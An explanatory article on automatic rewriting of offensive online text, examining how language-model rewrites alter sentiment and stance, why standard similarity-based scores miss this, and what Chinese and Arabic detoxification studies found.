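# How automatic rewriting of offensive text changes sentiment and stance, and how users see the result

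## Automatic rewriting of offensive text, and how a change of stance is measured

Automatic rewriting moderates online text by using software to replace an offensive message with a politer version. Offensive text means text with insults, profanity, slurs or threats, which technical papers mostly call "toxic". Researchers call the rewriting task detoxification, and it aims to remove the offence while keeping the meaning. These goals can conflict because anger and contempt are often part of what the author meant.

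Rewriting puts new words under the author's name, and a reader who sees only the result may have no way to tell that the wording was changed. Older moderation tools don't have this problem. Deletion removes the whole message, masking visibly covers the offending word with asterisks, and a warning asks the author to reconsider but leaves the wording to them. The argument for rewriting is that filtering throws away too much. Nogueira dos Santos, Melnyk and Padhi (2018), in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, pointed out that a reader may still want to know what an offensive post was about. They also thought that many users would drop the profanity if the notice that their post will be blocked came with a polite version they could post.

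Before a message is posted, the software can suggest a rewrite that the author is free to refuse. Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*, envisaged this use for their system, and Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, argue that detoxification tools should suggest changes and never enforce them. The software can also rewrite a message in transit, as in Roblox chat, after the author sends it and before anyone else sees it. Or it can rewrite the message on one reader's screen while other people see the original. The harm a bad rewrite does depends on where it happens. An author can catch a bad suggestion, but when a message is rewritten in transit, the whole audience may receive an opinion the author doesn't hold, and the author may never find out.

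It helps to ask separately whether a rewrite removes the offence, whether it keeps the author's view, and whether the author would accept the new words as their own. Software can check the first fairly well, but the second is much harder to check, and no score computed from the two texts can settle the third.

### How the task developed

Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues, at IBM, were the first to treat offensive language as a problem of style transfer, the task of changing how a text is written while keeping its content. They had no pairs of offensive and polite sentences to learn from, so they trained a network on separate sets of offensive and inoffensive text from Twitter and Reddit. A classifier steered the output towards inoffensive language, and a second step tried to reconstruct the original from each rewrite, which is hard when the rewrite has lost the content. The system tended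 to reuse one harmless substitute everywhere, producing sentences such as "you're big pathetic". Human-written pairs followed in 2022. For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to write polite versions of more than 12,000 English sentences and had other workers check the meaning and the offensiveness, spending about $812 in all. In the same year, Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani (2022), in *APPDIA*, released a set of Reddit comments reworded by expert sociolinguists. General-purpose language models later made special training optional. Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024), in *GPT-DETOX*, got good results by prompting GPT-3.5 Turbo with an instruction and a few examples. By 2025, language models were also writing the training pairs, in *SynthDetoxM* (2025) and in *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which used one model for all three of the crowd workers' jobs.

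Some offensive messages have no polite version. ParaDetox workers could press a button to mark such messages, and Logacheva and colleagues give an example: "I've finally understood that wiki is nothing but a bunch of American racists." The insult is the claim, so removing it leaves little. Workers produced an acceptable rewrite for only about 60 per cent of the 21,000 sentences they saw. Laugier and colleagues got only 427 usable rewordings from 2,500 answers, which they attributed partly to careless work and partly to comments that contained only insults, identity attacks or threats. A system that handles live messages will receive these too, and unless its builders gave it a way to decline, it will produce some polite sentence anyway.

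Some of the human rewriters for ParaDetox also softened the text, replacing neutral words like "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. *Text Detoxification* (2025), which defines the goal as keeping the author's "original stance and intent", criticizes the public datasets for often departing from the original stance. A model trained on such pairs will learn to soften the text as well as make it polite.

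### Sentiment, stance, attitude and intent

The requirement that a rewrite keep the original's meaning is too vague to test, so we split meaning into sentiment, stance, attitude and intent. Sentiment is how positive, neutral or negative a text sounds as a whole. Stance is whether the author supports, opposes or is neutral towards a particular person, thing or claim, called the target. Attitude is how the author evaluates the target, and how strongly, such as being annoyed, furious or contemptuous. Intent is what the author is trying to do with the message, such as complain, warn, mock or threaten.

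People often confuse sentiment with stance. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) separated the two by asking annotators different questions about the same set of more than 4,000 tweets. For sentiment, annotators saw only the tweet and said what kind of language the tweeter was using. For stance, they also saw a target and said what they could infer about the tweeter's view of it. One example tweet calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican lineup. When the target is Donald Trump, the stance is against him, even though the tweet praises Bush and never mentions Trump.

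People can also express support in negative language. "It's a disgrace that the council let the night bus die" is negative in sentiment, but its author is in favour of the night bus. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) reports that in two collections of tweets, more than half of those supporting their target were negative in sentiment. Sentiment alone is a fairly weak guide to stance. Mohammad and colleagues tested it using human sentiment labels, to avoid classifier error, and chose the best rule for converting sentiment to stance for each target. This scored 53.1 out of 100 on an F-score averaged over "for" and "against" and then over the five targets. Always guessing the most common stance scored 40.1, and a simple classifier using words and letter sequences scored 58.0.

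Here is an invented complaint with five rewrites.

| Version | Sentiment | Stance towards the timetable | Attitude | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "The new bus timetable is fucking useless, I've been late for work all week." | negative | against | furious | complain |
| Offensive word deleted: "The new bus timetable is useless, I've been late for work all week." | negative | against | angry, a notch down | complain |
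| Word softened: "The new bus timetable is rather useless, I've been late for work all week." | negative | against | annoyed | complain |
| Claim hedged: "The new bus timetable may not be ideal, and I have sometimes been late for work." | close to neutral | against, only just | mild doubt | complain, faintly |
| Complaint turned into a suggestion: "Could the new bus timetable include an earlier bus for people going to work?" | neutral | unclear | no judgement left | suggest |
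| Praise added: "The new bus timetable is a great step forward, though I've been late for work all week." | positive | for | approving, with a reservation | compliment |

All five rewrites remove the swear word, so all five pass a test for offence. Deleting or softening the word changes only the attitude, and some loss of intensity is probably unavoidable when profanity is removed. Both are local edits, which leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Hedging changes the sentiment as well as the attitude, and it almost removes the stance. The suggestion changes all four properties, so a bus company that counts complaints would not count it. Added praise also changes all four, and it is the only edit that reverses the author's stance. The hedge, the suggestion and the praise are over-polite rewrites, which remove the author's anger or criticism along with the offensive words.

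Real systems produce the same results. *DetoxLLM* (2024) lists outputs for a sentence that says, in disguised spelling, that government sucks the life out of an economy. One model returned "The actions of the government can negatively impact an economy", a claim few would dispute. Another wrote that the government "severely impacts the vitality" of an economy, which is stiff but keeps most of the criticism. Laugier and colleagues saw full reversals often enough to name the problem "position reversal". Their system turned "the most idiotic post i have ever read" into "the most important thing i have read on this thread". They suspect this comes from the training data, where offensive comments tend to be negative and civil ones supportive, so a model that learns to make text civil also learns to make it supportive.

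### The standard score

Most detoxification research grades a rewrite on three things, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Style accuracy (STA) comes from a classifier that estimates how likely it is that the rewrite is inoffensive. Content similarity (SIM) comes from a model that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places the text in a space where related texts lie close together. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Fluency (FL) is a machine estimate of whether the rewrite reads as normal language. Logacheva and colleagues used a grammar classifier for this, and later work compares the rewrite with a human-written one. The joint score multiplies the three for each text and averages over all $n$ texts:

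$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{STA}_i \times \mathrm{SIM}_i \times \mathrm{FL}_i$$

Multiplying the scores gives a low joint score to any system that does badly on one measure. A system that copies its input unchanged gets perfect similarity but almost no style accuracy, so its joint score is close to zero. It was 0.02 in the ParaDetox tests, which multiplied the three averages instead of averaging the products. A system that answers everything with "Have a nice day" also gets a low joint score, because its similarity is low.

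A rewrite that reverses a criticism can still score well on style accuracy, similarity and fluency. Logacheva and colleagues show an older system, CondBERT, turning "your types of examples are idiotic" into "your types of examples are very interesting". Style accuracy is near 1 because no insult remains, similarity is high because the topic and most of the words are unchanged, and the sentence is grammatical. Suppose the three scores are 0.99, 0.85 and 0.95, which gives a product of 0.80. Suppose also that the faithful rewrite "your types of examples are bad" has the same similarity and fluency, but the offence classifier gives it a style score of 0.90 because "bad" appears in many offensive comments. Its product is 0.73, lower than the reversal's. These figures are invented, but the formula allows this result.

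The joint score can differ greatly from human judgement across a whole test set. CondBERT scored 0.62, against 0.66 for human rewrites. But when six language researchers graded a sample by hand, only 15 per cent of CondBERT's outputs passed on offence, meaning and fluency together, and 25 per cent passed on meaning, although the average automatic similarity score was 0.77. Not all of these failures are reversals, and many are probably nonsense. A model trained on the ParaDetox pairs scored 0.68 automatically and 0.76 by hand, so the score's error varies between systems and can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount.

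Similarity scores are the weak part of the evaluation because they don't track which side the author is on. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017), the source of an early embedding-based version, reports that randomly paired sentences from positive and negative reviews score 0.863. The scores of 0.933 and 0.947 that Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues report on the same kind of measure are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from their own data. Newer encoders spread the scores out better but have the same problem with stance. In Laugier and colleagues' results, human rewrites of restaurant and business reviews, which were meant to reverse the reviewer's opinion, had a similarity of 80.2 per cent to their originals. Human rewrites of offensive news comments, which were meant to keep the opinion and remove the rudeness, had a similarity of 73.8 per cent. The texts differ in length and subject,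 so the comparison is rough, but a measure that tracked the author's view should have scored the news comments higher.

More recent evidence from a related task supports this. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) instructed embedding models to find arguments supporting or attacking a given claim. For the best model tested, 39.7 per cent of the results in one test were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Removing words like "supporting" from the instruction barely changed the similarity scores. Extra training reduced the share of wrong-side results to 2 per cent, but on another test set the model then retrieved more arguments that had the right stance but were on the wrong topic. Embeddings can apparently represent stance when trained to, but those used in the standard score were trained for general similarity.

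Part of the trouble is that style transfer research counts sentiment as a style, like formality and politeness, as Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Survey of Text Style Transfer*. By this definition, turning a negative review into a positive one leaves its "content" unchanged. *Style-transfer and Paraphrase* (2020) argues that this definition causes systematic errors when researchers judge whether two texts mean the same thing. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) classes some supposed styles as borderline because changing them loses a good deal of content.

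The scoring has since improved. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a shared task, a contest in which teams run their systems on the same data, where 60 per cent of the similarity score came from comparing the rewrite with a human-written one and 40 per cent from comparing it with the original. If the human version kept the criticism, a rewrite that reverses it should now score slightly lower. But both comparisons still use embeddings. The revised style measure that Protasov and colleagues propose also gives full marks to any rewrite that the classifier rates at least as inoffensive as the human version, so it does not penalise softening the text far more than politeness requires.

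### Counting who changed

The joint score doesn't measure stance, so researchers look for drift separately. Drift is a change in sentiment, stance or attitude between the original and the rewrite that the author did not ask for. Researchers usually run the same sentiment classifier on every original and every rewrite, then compare the results. *AraDetox* (2026) does this for Arabic posts with three classifiers. How informative this is depends on whether they compare the totals or the individual texts.

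Take 100 invented comments. The classifier calls 75 of them negative before rewriting and 55 after.

| | Negative after | Not negative after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negative before** | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| **Not negative before** | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| **Total after** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The totals show a net fall of 20 in negative comments, but the cells show that 30 comments changed label. Of these, 25 lost the negative label, a third of those that had it, and 5 gained it. A comment can gain the label because people also swear in praise, as one ParaDetox sentence does about a ham sandwich, and a system that misreads the swearing can turn praise into criticism. In the net figure, the 5 gains cancel 5 of the losses. The same totals would also fit a table in which 20 comments lost the label and none gained it, or one in which 45 lost it and all 25 comments that started without it gained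 it. With these totals, anywhere from 20 to 70 comments could have changed label.

The full table counts neutral and positive together as "not negative", so the 25 could be mostly hedges or mostly reversals. A table with three rows and three columns would separate them. Some of the 25 may also have kept their criticism and changed label only because the rewrite removed a swear word. Running careful human rewrites of the same comments through the same classifier, and counting how many labels change, would give an estimate of how often this happens. Some of the 50 that stayed negative may have been softened too, since fury and mild irritation share a label.

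Numerical sentiment scores are less coarse than labels, but averaging them can again mislead. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of language models rewriting arguments, expressed each text's change in sentiment as a percentage of its original score. The mean was a rise of about 629 per cent, while the median was a fall of about 15 per cent. When the original score is close to zero, even a small shift becomes a very large percentage, so a few texts can pull the mean far from the typical change.

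### Other checks

A stance classifier comes closer to measuring a change of stance because it takes a target as well as a text. However, someone has to name the target, which is easy for comments about a bus timetable and hard for live chat. Classifiers are also less accurate when the author expresses a stance indirectly. The classifier that Mohammad and colleagues built scored 62.5 on tweets with an opinion about the target and 37.9 on tweets with an opinion about something else. Newer models should do better than this one from 2016, but they use the same three labels, so if a rewrite changes the author's tone from furious to slightly annoyed, both versions are labelled "against".

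Entailment tests use a model that decides whether one statement follows from another. If the original and the rewrite each follow from the other, they make the same claim. The test has to run in both directions because a hedged rewrite can follow from the original even though it makes a weaker claim. For example, "the timetable is useless" implies "the timetable may not be ideal", but the reverse isn't true. The two-way test can also reject a good rewrite for leaving out an insult, such as the claim that somebody is an idiot. It is less useful when a complaint has become a question, since a question doesn't assert anything, and it misses most changes in tone.

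The remaining method is to ask people, and what they notice depends on the question. In the nine-language test set that Protasov and colleagues used, native speakers answered yes or no on whether the rewrite kept the meaning. A yes could mean anything from a perfect match to a complaint that had lost all its force. In the sample on the ParaDetox checking screen, raters decide whether "You realize that's stupid, don't you?" and "Do you realize that's wrong?" mean the same. Many people would answer yes, even though the second sentence drops the contempt. Raters also don't fully agree with each other. The researchers who graded the ParaDetox systems reached 0.67 on meaning, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

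Some researchers now use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades rewrites in place of people. Protasov and colleagues tested six LLM judges and found that, in most of the nine languages, a similarity score based on embeddings matched human raters' answers about meaning more closely than the judges did. But the raters answered only yes or no and were not asked about attitude, so a measure can match their answers closely and still miss a change in attitude.

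## Chinese complaints rewritten by 17 language models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese dataset, ToxiRewriteCN, to test whether language models can remove offensive language from a message while keeping the author's anger. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* introduces the problem with the example of a customer who complains about slow delivery, using words like "trash" and "idiot". If a keyword filter blocks the message, the customer service agent never sees the complaint. If a model rewrites it very politely, the agent mistakes it for a suggestion. If the rewrite drops the insults but still sounds angry, the agent understands that something went wrong and deals with it.

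This example is only an illustration, and Wang and colleagues didn't test how real agents read such messages. But the misreading is plausible, and it could hurt the customer more than blocking the message would. A customer whose message is blocked may notice and try again, but after an over-polite rewrite, the customer and the agent may both think the agent has understood the complaint.

### Building the dataset

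The messages come from six existing collections of offensive Chinese text. Wang and colleagues kept the messages labelled as general offensive language and dropped hate speech and attacks on groups. They had Qwen-Max, a commercial language model from Alibaba, recheck that the rest were offensive. They then kept only mild cases, where the offence seemed to come from anger or frustration and the writer wasn't attacking anybody. A manual check left 5,132 candidates.

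Qwen-Max drafted a rewrite of each candidate message, with instructions to replace only the offensive words and keep the emotional tone. Three native speakers with computer science degrees then reviewed the drafts. They discarded 2,856 messages (56 per cent) as too toxic and 709 (14 per cent) as not toxic. Of the other 1,567 drafts, they accepted 482 unchanged and corrected 1,085. The annotators then checked one another's work and removed 11 more messages, which left 1,556, each with a rewrite and a list of its offensive words.

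People had to correct 69 per cent of the drafts they kept. The drafts could have been over-polite, still offensive or badly worded, and Wang and colleagues don't separate these reasons, so the figure doesn't show how often Qwen-Max was over-polite. More surprisingly, the annotators rejected more than half of the 5,132 candidates as too toxic, although all of them had already passed a filter for mild toxicity and a manual check. Even trained annotators seem to find it hard to decide which messages can be rewritten.

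Annotators marked 恶心 ("disgusting"), which appears 230 times, as offensive more often than any other word. It is rude but also expresses the complaint writer's judgment, so a model has to replace it with something nearly as strong. An expletive such as 卧槽 (roughly "damn"), which appears 36 times, is easier to handle because a model can usually delete it without changing the criticism.

Leaving out hate speech and personal attacks makes the test easier than live moderation. The remaining messages contain a complaint or an opinion that can be kept without the insult. In *To Paraphrase or Not*, a study of comments from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, Ke, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that software should filter out hate speech and threats because no harmless version of them exists. When they had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite every comment, it succeeded with 45.9 per cent. In Wang and colleagues'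 test, 86.4 per cent of the same model's rewrites passed a toxicity classifier. The two studies used different comments, instructions and classifiers, so the gap is only a rough sign of how much the exclusions matter.

Ke and colleagues then added a step in which the model first decides whether a comment can be rewritten, and another that retries failed rewrites. This raised the success rate to 92.3 per cent, counting a correct decision to filter as a success. However, an over-polite rewrite can still count as a success. In their worked example, a commenter says that girls are obsessed with Ivy League degrees and that marriage doesn't require a Harvard diploma. The system rejects a first attempt, which says that women "tend to overvalue" such credentials, and accepts one that begins "Some individuals highly regard Ivy League credentials". A platform might well want the accepted version, but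 it no longer mentions women, so it loses the commenter's generalization about them along with the scorn.

### Toxic, neutral and polite

Wang and colleagues tested 17 models, nine commercial and eight open. Qwen3-235B is on both lists, apparently once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. They prompted each model, without giving examples, to rewrite the complaints while keeping the sentiment. A classifier then gave each rewrite one of three labels.

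A "toxic" rewrite is still offensive, a "polite" one is over-polite, and a "neutral" one is good. The "neutral" label is confusing because it doesn't mean neutral in sentiment. PostMindLab, the GitHub account that hosts the dataset, describes the neutral version as one that "preserves the original intent and sentiment". An invented example is "This delivery is a disgrace and I've had enough", which is inoffensive but clearly furious, so an ordinary sentiment classifier would label it negative.

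A rewrite that is still toxic probably keeps the author's view but exposes the reader to the offence, while a polite one protects the reader but misrepresents the author.

All the originals are offensive, so the share of rewrites with each of the three labels directly shows how the messages changed. Opposite changes can't cancel out, as they can when researchers compare totals before and after rewriting. But the labels are coarse. "Neutral" could cover both fury and mild annoyance, and "polite" could cover a formal complaint, a suggestion or outright praise, so the results don't show how often a model reversed the author's stance.

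The classifier may also favour rewrites that resemble its training examples. Wang and colleagues trained it on the dataset's own messages, with the originals labelled "toxic" and the human-approved rewrites labelled "neutral", then used it to grade new rewrites of the same messages. They don't explain where the "polite" training examples came from or give an accuracy figure for the classifier.

### What the models did

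The table gives the results for five contrasting models, in per cent. GPT-4o and GPT-o1 are from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash is from Google, and Llama3-8B is a small open model from Meta. GPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Content similarity is the usual embedding score multiplied by 100. The last column gives the share of rewrites that contain none of the words annotators marked as offensive.

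| Model | Polite | Neutral | Toxic | Content similarity | No marked word left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 93.8 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.3 | 57.8 | 20.9 | 92.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0 | 58.6 | 36.4 | 95.6 | 91.2 |
| GPT-o1 | 4.8 | 56.8 | 38.5 | 95.1 | 93.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 21.5 | 43.4 | 35.0 | 92.6 | 82.0 |

GPT-4o had the highest share of neutral rewrites among the 17 models, but a third of its rewrites still failed one way or the other. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and there don't seem to be published results for newer ones on this dataset.

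Wang and colleagues say that reasoning models such as GPT-o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro understand the task more deeply, because they rarely produced over-polite rewrites. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, produced them more often than any other model except the two small Llama models, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

Results for the two OpenAI models suggest a trade-off between avoiding toxicity and avoiding over-politeness. GPT-o1 wrote a third as many over-polite rewrites as GPT-4o but left about twice as many complaints toxic. Across all 17 models, the correlation between the polite share and the toxic share is −0.41, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off. This is weak evidence, because the three shares must add up to 100%, so a higher share of one tends to mean lower shares of the others anyway. Llama3-8B and the smaller Llama3-3B also don't fit the pattern, since they do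 badly on both measures. Without them, the correlation is −0.71.

For 11 of the 17 models, another model produced both fewer over-polite rewrites and fewer toxic ones, so these 11 had room to improve on both measures. GPT-4o, for example, did better than DeepSeek-R1 on both. Among the other six models, those with fewer over-polite rewrites had more toxic ones. Ordered from the lowest polite share to the highest, they are GPT-o1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Across that list, the polite share rises from 4.8 to 14.6 per cent, while the toxic share falls at every step, from 38.5 to 18.3 per cent.

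Some of that trade-off may come from the classifier. Only 6.8 per cent of GPT-o1's rewrites contained a marked word, yet the classifier labelled 38.5 per cent of them toxic, so at least 31.7 per cent were labelled toxic without containing any marked word. In some of these, the model may have chosen a new offensive word or written a sentence that is insulting as a whole. In others, the classifier may have mistaken anger for offence. Wang and colleagues similarly note that emotionally intense rewrites are more likely to be flagged as toxic, possibly because they keep the tone faithfully. Their separate yes-or-no toxicity classifier flagged 27.1 per cent of GPT-o1's rewrites, more than 11 points lower, although both classifiers were built from the same model and trained on overlapping data. If the classifiers do confuse anger with offence, a model that keeps the author's anger will look less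 safe than it is.

Wang and colleagues asked two native speakers who hadn't worked on the dataset to rewrite 30 of the messages, using the same prompt as the models. The classifier labelled few of these rewrites toxic and a high share neutral, and they also scored better than the models' rewrites on content similarity. At least for these 30 messages, people could apparently write versions that were angry enough and clean enough for the classifier, which counts against the idea that it can't tell anger from offence.

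Small models can also learn to make complaints neutral. Wang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 1,000 of the messages, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on the other 556. The share of its rewrites classified as neutral rose from 45.0 to 66.7 per cent, compared with 58.6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 on the same messages. Model size therefore does not fully explain the original result. But the classifier was trained to recognise neutral text from the same set of human-approved rewrites, so part of the gain may come from imitating their style.

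### Why content similarity missed it

Content similarity barely differs between the 17 models, ranging from 92.5 to 95.6, but the polite share ranges from 4.8 to 21.5 per cent and the toxic share from 18.3 to 40.2 per cent.

DeepSeek-R1 and the two small Llama models were over-polite most often and had the three lowest similarity scores. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly 50% more over-polite rewrites than GPT-4o and scored only 1.4 points lower on similarity, a difference that would hardly affect the three-part joint score.

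The four models with the highest similarity scores left between 36 and 40 per cent of their rewrites toxic, presumably because a model that changes less stays closer to the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on similarity and on all four measures that Wang and colleagues report under fluency. Those measures score how closely a rewrite matches the human-approved version. The human-approved versions also change little, so a rewrite that leaves in an insult can still match them well.

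### Emojis, homophones and dialogues

The overall figures combine five kinds of message. Just over half are single sentences, and most of the rest are single-turn dialogues (one exchange). A few are longer dialogues, with up to 13 turns and three people. The emoji and homophone messages come from ToxiCloakCN, an earlier dataset built to test whether software could still detect offensive words after they were disguised. Each disguised word was replaced with an emoji or with characters that sound the same, which are easy to find in Chinese because many characters share a pronunciation.

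The next table gives the share of rewrites that the classifier labelled toxic, in per cent, with the number of messages of each kind.

| Model | Single sentences (819) | Emojis (49) | Homophones (39) | Single-turn dialogues (615) | Longer dialogues (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 28.8 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.4 | 32.7 | 38.5 | 33.7 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.4 | 73.5 | 59.0 | 46.5 | 64.7 |
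| GPT-o1 | 19.7 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 56.9 | 82.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.4 | 67.3 | 46.2 | 30.2 | 52.9 |

Three of the columns are based on very few messages. A single emoji message accounts for two percentage points and a single longer dialogue for three, so the ranking of the models within those columns doesn't mean much. But all 17 models left a larger share of both the emoji messages and the homophone messages toxic than of the single sentences, and for most models the gap is large.

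The models seem to have missed the insult in emoji messages or failed to remove all of it. Over-politeness was mostly not the problem, as Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote no over-polite rewrites of the 49 emoji messages and GPT-4o wrote four. DeepSeek-V3 removed every marked word from these messages, but the classifier still labelled 17 of its rewrites toxic. A moderation system that relies on such rewriting may therefore let a disguised insult through while rewriting a plain complaint.

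Dialogues matter more for the overall result because there are so many of them. The models left more offence in dialogues than in single sentences, with a few exceptions such as Llama3-8B in single-turn dialogues. Wang and colleagues explain that in longer dialogues offence can build up over several turns, so there may be no single word to replace. They also write that the toxic share rose in these dialogues without a rise in polite rewrites. That is true of GPT-4o, which was over-polite in 1 of 34 rewrites, but not of the small Llama models, since Llama3-8B was over-polite in 13 and Llama3-3B in 16.

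Llama3-8B did poorly overall for two separate reasons. In single sentences, it mainly failed to remove the offence, and it was over-polite only 11.6 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4o. In single-turn dialogues, it was over-polite 35.5 per cent of the time, and single-turn and multi-turn dialogues together produced about 70 per cent of all its over-polite rewrites. Wang and colleagues compare the over-polite style to customer service. One possible reason for it is that developers train chat models to answer people courteously, and a small model may do the same when its input looks like a conversation.

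Content similarity is even less informative for dialogues. GPT-4o's score rose from 90.7 for single sentences to 98.6 for single-turn dialogues and 98.9 for longer ones, while the share of toxic rewrites also rose. This is probably because much of a dialogue is inoffensive text that the model copies unchanged, and this text affects the score more than the few offensive words do. Similarly, if a model turned the one angry sentence in a long message into a compliment, the score would probably hardly change.

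### The preference test

Wang and colleagues also checked whether people agree that the emotion-preserving rewrites are better. They showed annotators two rewrites of each of 100 messages in random order, one neutral in the dataset's sense and one over-polite. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had written the rewrites. Asked which one better preserved the author's intent while removing the offence, the annotators chose the neutral rewrite 79 times.

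A result of 79 out of 100 pairs is well beyond chance. If each pair is an independent choice, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 86. The result applies mainly to single sentences and single-turn dialogues, which made up 92 of the pairs. Wang and colleagues don't say how many annotators took part, or whether more than one person judged each pair.

The question also favoured the neutral rewrites. Each pair contained a neutral rewrite, chosen because it kept the author's sentiment, and a polite one, chosen because it didn't. The annotators were asked which better kept the author's intent, so their answers mostly confirm that people see the difference between the two categories. The 21 pairs in which they chose the polite version are more interesting. Perhaps the polite rewrite had kept the complaint in more formal words, or the neutral one had kept some of the offence.

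A recipient might prefer the polite version even after agreeing that the angry one is more faithful. A customer service agent, for example, might want to know that a customer is furious, or might be glad not to read another angry message. The annotators had to infer the writers' intent from the text. The writers themselves did not judge which version was closer to what they meant, or say whether they would have sent either one.

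## Arabic posts before and after rewriting: sentiment falls while similarity stays high

*AraDetox*, a dataset released in August 2026 by Mo El-Haj of VinUniversity and Lancaster University, contains 10,500 harmful Arabic posts and 84,000 rewrites. The posts are harsher than those in the Chinese dataset, which left out hate speech. El-Haj ran ordinary sentiment classifiers on the posts before and after rewriting, whereas the Chinese dataset's builders trained a special classifier to spot over-polite rewrites. Content similarity between posts and rewrites is high throughout, but in one set of rewrites, at least 32 per cent of the posts that a classifier had labelled negative lost that label.

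### Eight versions of each post

The posts average 13 words and come from ten earlier collections of Arabic hate speech and abuse. El-Haj had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite every post in Modern Standard Arabic and in three spoken dialects (Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian). Modern Standard Arabic is the formal variety that newspapers, schools and officials use across the Arab world. Hardly anyone speaks it at home, and people mostly argue and swear in dialect.

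El-Haj told the models to preserve each post's meaning, target, stance, criticism, sentiment and intent, and to write from the author's point of view. They also had to remove insults, slurs, threats and "unnecessarily inflammatory wording". These instructions can conflict because inflammatory wording expresses much of a post's sentiment, and the models had to determine how much of that wording was unnecessary.

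Some outputs were refusals, and others described the author in the third person, as in "The speaker appears unhappy with the government's stance". El-Haj had the models redo these, along with rewrites that substantially changed the meaning, and a native speaker checked each batch. The published rewrites are therefore better than what the two models produce without these checks, and a live system that lacked them would probably stray further from the original posts.

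### Similarity and sentiment side by side

El-Haj measured content similarity with embeddings from multilingual-e5-large, an open model, and sentiment with three classifiers built on CAMeLBERT, a family of Arabic language models. One classifier was trained on dialectal Arabic (DA), one on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and one on a mixture (Mix).

The table shows results from the Mix classifier, which labelled 72.4 per cent of the original posts negative. The last column gives the smallest share of those posts that could have lost the label, given the totals.

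| Version | Content similarity | Negative after rewriting (%) | Negative posts that lost the label (%, at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard Arabic | 0.924 | 49.2 | 32 |
| GPT-5, Gulf | 0.930 | 68.6 | 5 |
| GPT-5, Levantine | 0.930 | 69.6 | 4 |
| GPT-5, Egyptian | 0.927 | 66.4 | 8 |
| Gemini, standard Arabic | 0.919 | 53.2 | 27 |
| Gemini, Gulf | 0.924 | 65.5 | 10 |
| Gemini, Levantine | 0.928 | 67.4 | 7 |
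| Gemini, Egyptian | 0.925 | 65.2 | 10 |

The other two classifiers gave similar results. They labelled 74 and 75 per cent of the originals negative, compared with 54 and 53 per cent of GPT-5's standard Arabic versions.

GPT-5's standard Arabic and Gemini's Gulf Arabic rewrites have the same average similarity score, 0.924, although the share of negative posts fell by 23 points in the first and 7 in the second. Both standard Arabic versions rank near the bottom on similarity, but the eight averages differ by at most 0.011, and some of that difference may come from the change of dialect.

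El-Haj also points out that every rewrite scored above 0.70, but almost any pair of texts might pass that threshold, because scores from this family of models nearly always fall between about 0.7 and 1.0. The developers explain on Hugging Face's *multilingual e5 base* page, which covers a smaller model in the family, that this range is an expected result of the training method and that only the order of the scores matters. El-Haj doesn't give a score for randomly paired posts, which would show how much of the 0.92 comes simply from comparing two short, hostile Arabic texts.

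### What the totals imply

El-Haj published the share of negative posts before and after rewriting, but not how many individual posts changed label. The totals still set a minimum. Let $B$ be the percentage of posts that are negative before rewriting and $A$ the percentage afterwards. Let $L$ be the percentage of all posts that lose the negative label and $G$ the percentage that gain it. Then

$$A = B - L + G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = B - A + G \ge B - A.$$

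For GPT-5's standard Arabic and the Mix classifier, $L$ is at least 72.41 − 49.20 = 23.21 per cent of all posts, or about 2,440 posts. That minimum is 32 per cent of the posts that started out negative (23.21 / 72.41), compared with 28 per cent with the DA classifier and 29 per cent with the MSA classifier.

The true figure is higher if any posts gained the negative label. If all 27.59 per cent of posts that weren't negative had gained it, $L$ would reach its maximum of 50.80, and 70 per cent of the originally negative posts would have lost the label. That is very unlikely, but some gains are plausible. For example, a classifier might fail to detect a sarcastic insult but correctly label the plain criticism that replaces it.

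El-Haj gives only the share classified as negative, so the figures can't show how many criticisms turned into praise. But the posts and rewrites are public, so anyone could rerun the classifiers and count the changes post by post.

### Formal Arabic and dialect

In the dialect versions, the negative share fell by only about 2 to 7 points, depending on the model, dialect and classifier. Each model wrote its standard and dialect versions in one answer, from the same posts and instructions.

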